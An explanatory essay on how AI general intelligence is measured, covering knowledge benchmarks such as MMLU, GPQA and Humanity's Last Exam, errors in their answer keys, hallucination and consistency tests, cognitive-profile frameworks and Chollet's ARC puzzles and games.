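Since 2020, the usual way to show that a language model has become more intelligent has been to test it on as many subjects as possible. This works quite well with people, and intelligence tests such as the Wechsler scales include vocabulary and general knowledge questions alongside abstract puzzles. The psychologist Raymond Cattell argued that knowledge correlates with other abilities because people acquire it by applying their reasoning ability to whatever they come across. Two pupils who attend the same lessons remember different amounts, partly because one understood more at the time.

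Inferring general intelligence from wide knowledge relies on people having little time to learn. Anyone who knows a good deal of law, virology and medieval history must be a fairly efficient learner, because a lifetime is too short for a slow learner to learn that much. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read them all. A model trained on that much text could acquire the same knowledge even if it learned very inefficiently.

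Wide knowledge is weaker evidence of general intelligence in models than in people, but it is still evidence. Many exam questions require more than recalling a sentence, and models that do better on exams have usually done better at other things too. The strength of this evidence depends on the questions, and each time models began to score well, researchers wrote questions whose answers were harder to look up.

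### Three exams

The first of the big exams was Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free sources, such as practice papers for the American medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each has four options, so random guessing earns about 25%. GPT-3, the largest model the team tested, scored 43.9%, and its smaller versions scored close to chance. The best result, 48.9%, came from UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained specifically to answer questions.

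MMLU has two human baselines. Online workers with no particular expertise scored 34.5%. For experts, the team estimated 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real candidates where an exam board had published it and educated guesses elsewhere. The estimate therefore describes a person with expert knowledge of law, virology, philosophy and the other subjects tested, and no such person took the exam. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on the leaderboard site Codesota, reports that leading models passed 90% on MMLU in 2024 and that the top models score about 91% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question.

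In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of multiple-choice questions designed so that people couldn't answer them by searching the web. They paid people who had or were studying for PhDs in biology, physics and chemistry to write the questions. Other experts in the same field answered each question and suggested revisions. Then three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it, with unlimited time and access to the whole web except AI assistants. The writers earned bonuses for questions that the experts got right and the outsiders got wrong. Experts got 65% right, GPT-4 got 39%, and the outsiders got 34%, though the outsiders spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

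Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions on which the experts agreed and most outsiders answered incorrectly. The figures of 65% and 34% often appear beside these scores, but they describe the original, larger set. The experts' results on Diamond would be too high to use as a baseline, because the team chose the questions partly by whether those experts had answered them correctly. OpenAI later gave Diamond to a new group of people with PhDs, who scored 69.7%. GPT-6 Astra has the top score in *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the results page of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of models. It scored 96.3%, equivalent to missing about seven questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed Diamond from its overall index in September because it had reached saturation, the point at which a benchmark's scores no longer distinguish the best systems.

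Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, was supposed to last longer. Scale AI, a data company, built it with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes, according to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. About a quarter of the 2,500 questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. Questions went on to two rounds of expert review only if leading models had failed to answer them correctly, according to the research group Epoch AI.

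At the test's launch, GPT-4o scored about 3% and OpenAI's o1 about 8%. The test's makers had already discarded the questions that models could answer, which explains why the first results looked so different from those on other tests (University of Sydney, 2026). Good students would also score badly if their teacher removed every question that any of them had got right. For the same reason, the rise in scores since then probably overstates how much more the models know.

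Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen quickly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5% on the 2,158 questions without images. The AGI Society lists 57.2% for Astra, but Astra used tools, so the two models' scores aren't directly comparable. The makers published no human baseline for the exam as a whole. A useful one is hard to imagine, since even the contributors would fail most of the questions outside their own fields.

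### Errors in the answer keys

Models lost some of those marks for correct answers that the answer key counted as wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of the exam's questions had errors, such as a wrong official answer, two correct options or a question too vague to answer. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% had errors, so even someone with perfect knowledge of virology would score badly on that part. On MMLU overall, a system that knew everything would probably score in the mid-90s, so small differences between models scoring above 90% meant very little.

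The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam was sharper. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, used a literature-searching AI and human experts to check the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, plus or minus about four percentage points. For example, the official answer for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, which is probably not a gas and is probably more reactive than a typical noble gas.

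FutureHouse blamed the review process. The exam's makers had told reviewers that they needn't fully check an explanation if doing so would take more than five minutes. The filter made the problem worse because it kept only questions that models "failed," and a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Such questions are rare among submissions, but they are very likely to pass the filter.

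The makers replied with a review in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. They said this was similar to the rate for other exams at this level, and they started a version that they would keep revising. Part of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from differences in what each side counted as an error, since specialists disagree about questions at the edge of their field. But even 18% is large compared with the few points that separated the leading models on the exam in late 2025.

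Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 exam questions in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted only about a quarter unchanged, revised nearly half, and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions were to the worked explanations, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of the official answers were wrong. The original exam had made models look worse than they were. Seven leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and gained far more on the questions whose wording or answer had been faulty.

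The makers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions divided equally between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to it in October and found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 68%, followed by Astra with 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, so the whole difference came from the knowledge questions, where Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%. The leading models do worse at recalling facts than at reasoning, which is a little surprising given how often critics describe them as machines for regurgitating text.

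### Knowing and guessing

A single average can conceal large differences between subjects. GPT-3 averaged 43.9% on MMLU, but it scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, where random guessing would score about 25%. High averages can conceal gaps too. If all 57 subjects counted equally, a model that scored perfectly in 52 of them and guessed blindly in the other five would average 93%.

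An ordinary exam also gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know," so a model can only gain by guessing. Guessing is harmless in an exam, but it could hurt someone who asks about the dose of a drug.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that scores the two separately. Artificial Analysis, their employer, wrote 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The current version has 3,000 questions, all private, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models have no tools and may decline to answer. Besides accuracy, the firm reports a "hallucination rate," which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

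incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator leaves out questions the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort in November. This means that, of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 59% wrongly and declined the rest. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, gives 177 wrong answers and declines the other 123. Its hallucination rate is 177 ÷ 300, or 59%, but only about one in five of the answers it gives is wrong. Suppose a more cautious model gets 400 right, gives 24 wrong answers and declines 576. Its rate is 24 ÷ 600, or 4%, and about one in eighteen of its answers is wrong. The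 first model has far more knowledge, but a person who can't check the answers might reasonably prefer the second.

The real results show a similar trade-off. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Fable answered 79% of the questions correctly and led with a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. Its net score was still high because each correct answer offsets a wrong one. This weighting is more suitable for a quiz than for a pharmacy, where a wrong answer can harm a patient.

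A low rate doesn't show that a model knows a lot, or even that it is good at judging what it knows, so the rate is only useful alongside accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%.

Models have improved quickly on this test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13. The questions have changed a little since then, but far too little to explain a rise from 13 to 67.

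### Easy questions, every time

We expect someone who can answer graduate-level physics questions to be able to count coffee mugs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests whether this holds for AI systems. The Google DeepMind benchmark, released on November 24, has 544 simple questions, some about text and some about pictures. For example, the system must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

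The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models answer every question several times. Under the main scoring rule, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on every attempt.

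The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt, and 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. When every attempt had to succeed, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Weaker models dropped much more, by up to 80 points. The best models could answer every question at least some of the time but lacked consistency, which an exam that asks each question once would barely have shown.

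A few percentage points of accuracy matter more when a system has to be right many times in a row. If it had a 97% chance of getting each step right and its errors were independent, it would complete a 25-step job without a mistake only 47% of the time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, makes the same point about AI agents that work without supervision.

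These results overstate how often models slip on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues used only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in spring 2026, and they deliberately chose ones where a failure would look absurd. The same kind of filter produced the low early scores on Humanity's Last Exam. People also make careless mistakes, particularly on repetitive questions such as a fourth near-identical picture of mugs. And 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, where letting the model reason for longer helped much less than it did on text. Many of the failures may therefore be due more to weak visual perception than to weak reasoning.

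The results support Mitchell's warning that a machine may pass an exam and still lack abilities that any human candidate would have. An examiner has to check these simple abilities too, more than once.

### What a high score does establish

A high score is still impressive if the answer key is sound and the model hasn't seen the questions. Astra's 96.3% on GPQA Diamond shows that it can apply specialist knowledge in biology, physics and chemistry, and answer closed questions more accurately than people with PhDs in those subjects. No human can do this across all three. The score also rules out the kind of narrowness seen in Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

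The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) present Humanity's Last Exam as a measure of performance on closed academic questions in their paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The test's makers have said from the start that a high score alone would not indicate AGI. Every question on the test has an answer that somebody already knew. Researchers, by contrast, spend much of the day deciding which question to ask, and most other workers rarely meet a problem that comes with all the relevant facts and one correct answer.

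General intelligence does not require a high score on tests of knowledge. Nearly every adult would fail Humanity's Last Exam, and most would fail GPQA. GPT-3 scored nine points higher on MMLU than online workers, who scored 34.5%, but it could not hold down a job, raise children or learn a new card game in an evening, as those workers presumably could.

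## Can general intelligence be scored as a profile of human abilities?

An adult who would fail Humanity's Last Exam can still remember yesterday's conversation, follow a film and notice that a friend is upset. Several groups of researchers have looked for a systematic way to test such abilities. They list human mental abilities, test an AI system on each one, and report a cognitive profile, a set of scores that compares the system with people on each ability.

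### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework supplied the idea of grading machines against the spread of human performance. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rank a system's performance on a task among adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English prose only with that of people fluent in English. The levels are:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
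- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

"Levels of AGI" rates a system's generality separately from its performance. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. A general system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and its level is the one it reaches on most of them. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at most other tasks, so the paper rated them "Emerging AGI." It suggested that "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

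The list of tasks determines how demanding that level is. If the list includes professional work, a Competent AGI would have to match the median programmer, the median translator and the median tax adviser, which no person can do. If it includes only things that nearly everyone learns, an ordinary adult would qualify. Morris and colleagues left the list open and proposed no benchmark. They argued that nobody can write down every task a general intelligence could do, so testers should keep adding new ones. They expected the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too.

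The word "most" also allows a system to fail every task that involves memory and still reach the Competent level, as long as those tasks are a minority. The group called the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite for generality, but it didn't decide whether any particular task should be compulsory.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, did write a list. They define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its cognitive abilities, and they took the abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. (One of the 33 authors, Kevin McGrew, is among the psychologists who developed it.)

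The theory comes from giving many tests to large numbers of people and seeing which scores rise and fall together. People who are good at repeating digits backwards, for example, also tend to be good at other tasks that involve holding information in mind, so psychologists infer a shared ability and call it working memory. More than a century of this work, known as factor analysis, has produced a hierarchy with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad ones above them, and general intelligence at the top. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give in person now follow this hierarchy.

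Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each of them ten points.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense and facts that most educated people have met | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognizing letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
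| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
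| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The ten points in each domain are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people know or believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. GPT-5 scored 7 because it missed two of the induction points and the adaptation point. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player is told only whether each move was right and has to work out the sorting rule from that.

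GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and a third of that gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. It is debatable how much gains in these areas reflect intelligence. Weighting the domains equally also has some odd effects. The speed domain consists of ten simple tasks worth one point each, so moving a mouse pointer quickly counts as much as adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

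Hendrycks and colleagues' test is a set of task descriptions with examples, and graders choose the best tests available at the time. This would make it hard for a developer to train for, but two graders could reach different totals for the same system. It is also unclear what a real well-educated adult would score. The sample questions ask for the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and I suspect most graduates would lose a few points. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which requires more than a degree. The published totals also stop at GPT-5, so a grader would need to repeat the work to score Astra.

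### Does a notebook count as memory?

GPT-5's most conspicuous score is its zero for storing long-term memories. Tasks in this domain include following a format the user explained earlier in the week and summarizing the end of a draft novel the user shared the day before.

Developers can work around this weakness by putting a huge amount of text, such as all the code for a product, into the model's context window, which is everything it can take in at once, or by letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because a strong ability compensates for a weak one. They argue that the workarounds are expensive, fail when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience, and make systems look more general than they are.

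Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, would measure only how well a system remembers, not how it does so, in DeepMind's newer framework. Suppose an assistant writes notes after every conversation and reads them before the next one. It can tell the novelist how the draft ended, so they would count it as having remembered. Hendrycks and colleagues would regard the notes as hiding a defect, but they might also have to give the assistant the points, because their tasks describe only behavior.

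Longer tests could largely settle whether notes are a poor substitute for memory. If they are, an assistant that relies on them should do worse than a person after both have worked on the same project for a month. Equal performance would make it hard to say what the assistant lacks.

### Ten faculties and a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 framework also has ten parts, but different ones. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics and literacy have no category of their own. Neither does speed, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although the group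 would still measure it.

An examiner gives the system several tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty as far as possible and vary in format and difficulty. Developers should not have access to them, and an outside party should check the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks, and the examiner then calculates what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might beat 95% of them at reasoning and 20% at social cognition, and the profile would show both figures with no overall score.

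It would be unusual for a person to score above the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so, which is (½)¹⁰. People's abilities are correlated, so the real share would be higher, but probably still a minority. A machine could therefore fall short of this standard and still be as evenly able as many of the people in the sample.

When the framework came out, Burnell and colleagues could illustrate it only with hypothetical systems. Good tests existed for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but there were large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the better tests were public. DeepMind therefore held a competition with Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Entries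 were due by mid-April (Burnell and colleagues).

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games that won an executive functions prize. In some of the games, the player chooses each turn between gathering resources by hand and building a farm that will produce them later. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need to change plan. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small model, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this was "a critical mistake," then that "I must finish what I started," and kept building.

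In the other set, the player has to discover which creatures beat which in battle. Qwen3-30B, another small model, found the best matchup on its third turn but kept rechecking worse ones until about turn 13, when the rules reversed and the information became useless. All five human testers found these battles trivial.

These failures are informative because an adult would probably avoid them and the games need almost no knowledge. But five testers are far from the large, representative sample the framework calls for. zxsimon also admits that success at Turn Bench may not carry over to real work.

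DeepMind's own Humanity's First Exam followed in November. According to Faisal, it covers 20 basic capabilities, including counting, comparing and following directions. Its consistency score is useful, but it doesn't show a model's percentile in the human population. A collection of tests like these does not yet provide a full profile across ten faculties.

### Minimal AGI

Shane Legg, who co-wrote both DeepMind frameworks, has proposed a test that gives a simpler result. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes his scale, on which "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

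Under Legg's proposed test, a candidate for minimal AGI would first have to pass a comprehensive set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system would then spend months looking for a weak point. If they couldn't find one, Legg would consider minimal AGI achieved.

Any fixed list of questions may miss some of a machine's failures. The search is more likely to find them because the searchers can adapt their questions to the system. But they would need a rule about what counts as a weakness. People misremember events, fall for optical illusions and make mistakes in long calculations, so months of hostile testing would find weaknesses in anyone. The sensible rule is to count only failures on tasks that most people can do, which is how Morris and colleagues would show that a system is not an AGI.

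Even with that rule, current systems would probably fail. GPT-6.2 Astra still got some of the simple questions in Humanity's First Exam wrong, and a team with months to test it would surely find more weaknesses. Legg doesn't expect systems to keep failing for long. In the interview that The Decoder reported, he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

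Legg's test fails a system for a single serious weakness, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues add up points, so a system can make up for a zero in one domain with high marks elsewhere. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this and proposes a different way to combine the same scores, the generalized mean. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

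The number p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 1% in the tenth.

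- Arithmetic mean: (9 × 90 + 1) ÷ 10 ≈ 81%
- Geometric mean: (90⁹ × 1)^(1/10) ≈ 57%
- Harmonic mean: 10 ÷ (9/90 + 1/1) ≈ 9%

The choice of mean also affects which improvements seem worth making. For example, the developers of a system with nine strong domains and one weak one could perfect the nine or raise the weak one from 1% to 10%.

| Domain scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
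| Nine at 90%, one at 1% | 81% | 57% | 9% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |

The developers would raise the arithmetic mean far more by perfecting the strong domains, but they would raise the other two more by working on the weak one.

Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls from 58% to 24%. GPT-5's domain scores in the table above add up to 57, not 58.

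I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but replacing zeros with 1% would give about 39%, and nobody can measure memory finely enough to say which is right. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult puzzle test, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, and the scores would have been close to a different average if the puzzles had been easier.

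The results also depend on how finely the examiner divides the abilities. When Fourati applies the same approach within the domains, GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing drops to almost nothing because the model scored zero for rhythm, musical judgment and hearing the separate sounds in words. Plenty of intelligent adults can't keep a beat, and with enough subdivisions most people would have a zero somewhere.

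There is still a reasonable case for a stricter average. Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that the weakest component often limits a complex system. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They compare intelligence to an engine held back by its worst part, and warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

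The case of Henry Molaison suggests why people disagree about how to average ability scores. After brain surgery in 1953, he lost almost all his ability to form new lasting memories of facts and events. Two years later he scored above average on an intelligence test, yet he needed care for the rest of his life. If his memory were scored as zero, the geometric mean of his scores would also be zero, which would be absurd as a measure of his intelligence because it ignores his strengths. An arithmetic mean would count those strengths but almost conceal the memory loss, which matters to anyone asking whether he could have held his old job alone.

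Minimum standards are an alternative to averages of any kind. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) would place a system at a given level only if it reached a threshold in every family of abilities, and would judge each family by the system's worst set of results. Everyone could then see which requirement the system missed. Somebody still has to choose the thresholds, but it is easier to argue about how much memory a job requires than about the right value of p.

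### Do human abilities fit machines?

Psychologists found these groups of abilities by studying people, and the groups may not exist in machines. Children learn their letters before they write essays, so a person who writes a good essay almost certainly knows the alphabet. GPT-4 scored 6 out of 10 for reading and writing, with full marks for writing but none for letters, a category with questions such as which letter is missing from "do_r." That combination would be very strange in a person, but language models take in text as tokens rather than single letters, so a model can write well without having learned much about spelling.

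The objection is serious because every test is a sample. A psychologist gives someone 20 reasoning problems to predict how that person would do on thousands of others, and correlations found in earlier studies justify the prediction. If a machine's results on different reasoning tasks are not related in the same way, its score is evidence of little beyond its performance on those 20 problems. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that human psychological tests might lack construct validity for machines and that researchers should check this before using them. zxsimon makes a similar point about usefulness, since decades of research link people's test results to their success at work, but there is little comparable evidence for language models.

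Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only example of general intelligence we have. They also test narrow abilities one at a time because a system might pass a broader task by relying on another strength. This helps. For example, GPT-4's trouble with letters came to light only because letters had their own item. But no test can include every narrow ability, and the list of these abilities also came from studies of people.

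Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for machines, and that machines will probably have abilities that people lack. Some machines already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. They call their ten faculties a starting point and say that the faculties describe what a system can do, regardless of how it does it.

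That is a good defense of the framework as a checklist. If most adults can learn a new procedure by watching someone and a system can't, the system lacks part of human generality, however its other abilities are organized. The defense is weaker for high scores, because a system in the 80th percentile on five attention tasks might do badly on a sixth that any person with the same score would find easy.

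Researchers could test whether the faculties are real divisions in machines by giving many models several tasks for each faculty. If they are, a model's results on one attention task should predict its results on other attention tasks better than they predict its results on reasoning tasks. A rise in all the scores wouldn't be enough to show this, because models trained with more computing power tend to be better at nearly everything.

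## Can a system learn an unfamiliar task as efficiently as a person?

A cognitive profile records what a system can do now, but little about how it became able to do it. François Chollet thinks this leaves out the most important part. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), the paper that introduced his puzzles, argues that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a given task by building their own knowledge into a program or by training it on unlimited data. Deep Blue's engineers achieved world-class chess in this way. In the extreme case, a program that looked up the right response to every situation in an enormous table would perform perfectly without having learned anything.

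Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks and weights them, but for a single task it comes down to

efficiency = generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He measures all three terms against the shortest program that can do the task to the required standard. Generalization difficulty is the share of that program that the simplest explanation of the training examples doesn't supply, so the learner has to work it out. Priors are the share that the system contained before it started. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again when it reappears, so a slow learner accumulates more experience.

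Suppose two systems learn a card game to the same standard, so that a tournament would rank them as equals. The game's difficulty is 0.5, and both systems start with priors of 0.2. The first learns everything the first time it sees it, for a total experience of 0.3, so its efficiency is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The second has to see the same material six times, which raises its experience to 1.8 and lowers its efficiency to 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25.

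As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because there is no general way to find the shortest program. But the formula suggests how to design a practical test. The tasks should be new to everyone, including the developers, and should require only knowledge that every test-taker has. The examiner should either limit or measure how much experience each test-taker gets.

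Developers can make a system skilled at a task through extensive training, so ARC Prize rejects definitions of AGI based on the ability to do paid work. Chollet instead defines intelligence as learning efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. That doubt seems right, since an elderly judge may be very bad at learning new software and still reason extremely well about a case.

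### From grids to games

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on colored grids. The solver sees a few pairs of before-and-after grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist.

Here is an invented puzzle of this kind. In each example pair, the "before" grid has three gray rectangles on a black background, and one of them turns red in the "after" grid. In the first pair, the red rectangle is the tallest, the farthest left and the largest in area, so any of these could be the rule. In the second, the tallest and largest rectangle is on the right, and it turns red, which rules out position. In the third, a short, wide rectangle has the largest area but stays gray, while the tallest turns red, which leaves only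 height. The test grid has five rectangles, and the solver must get every cell of the answer right.

Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing the answers to old ones helps little. Language models made almost no progress for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called the result a "step-function increase," even though OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles.

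ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format and harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says people take about 300 seconds to solve one of these puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one from the first set. The new puzzles stayed difficult for AI systems for less than two years. The best scores in ARC Prize's *Results* are now 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

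In both earlier versions, the solver receives all the evidence at the start. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, makes the player look for it. Each of its 135 games appears on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colors, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

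In the game cd82, for example, the player sees a container, some paint, and a pattern in the top-left corner. One key rotates the container, and another dips it in the paint. The player has to realize that the container's orientation determines which side gets the color, and that the aim is to reproduce the pattern. The player can then do this by rotating the container before dipping it.

Eight of the 11 people who tried the game cd82 finished all six levels. Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero when it played in spring 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows from the recorded moves that Opus discovered the rotation by its fourth action and the dipping by its sixth, but never combined them. GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for a game about falling sand. A model could also finish a level without understanding the game. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while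 wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It carried that belief into the second level, which required pushing objects, and never recovered.

### How well people play

To find out how people learn the games, ARC Prize paid members of the public about $130 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished. It didn't tell them that the study was related to AI. The *ARC-AGI-3* report records 486 people making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it.

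ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that some people finished each one. All ten testers who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that people finished 145 of their 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%, and those games are easier than the hidden ones. Some testers probably gave up too soon, since half of all attempts in the study lasted less than seven and a half minutes and moving to another game gave them another chance to earn $5.

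At first, ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the second-best player's number of actions. It switched to the median because the old baseline made luck too important. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice put the lowest possible count out of reach, however well the person played afterwards. The score for a level is

(human baseline ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

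An AI that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level. One that takes 20 actions scores 25%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%.

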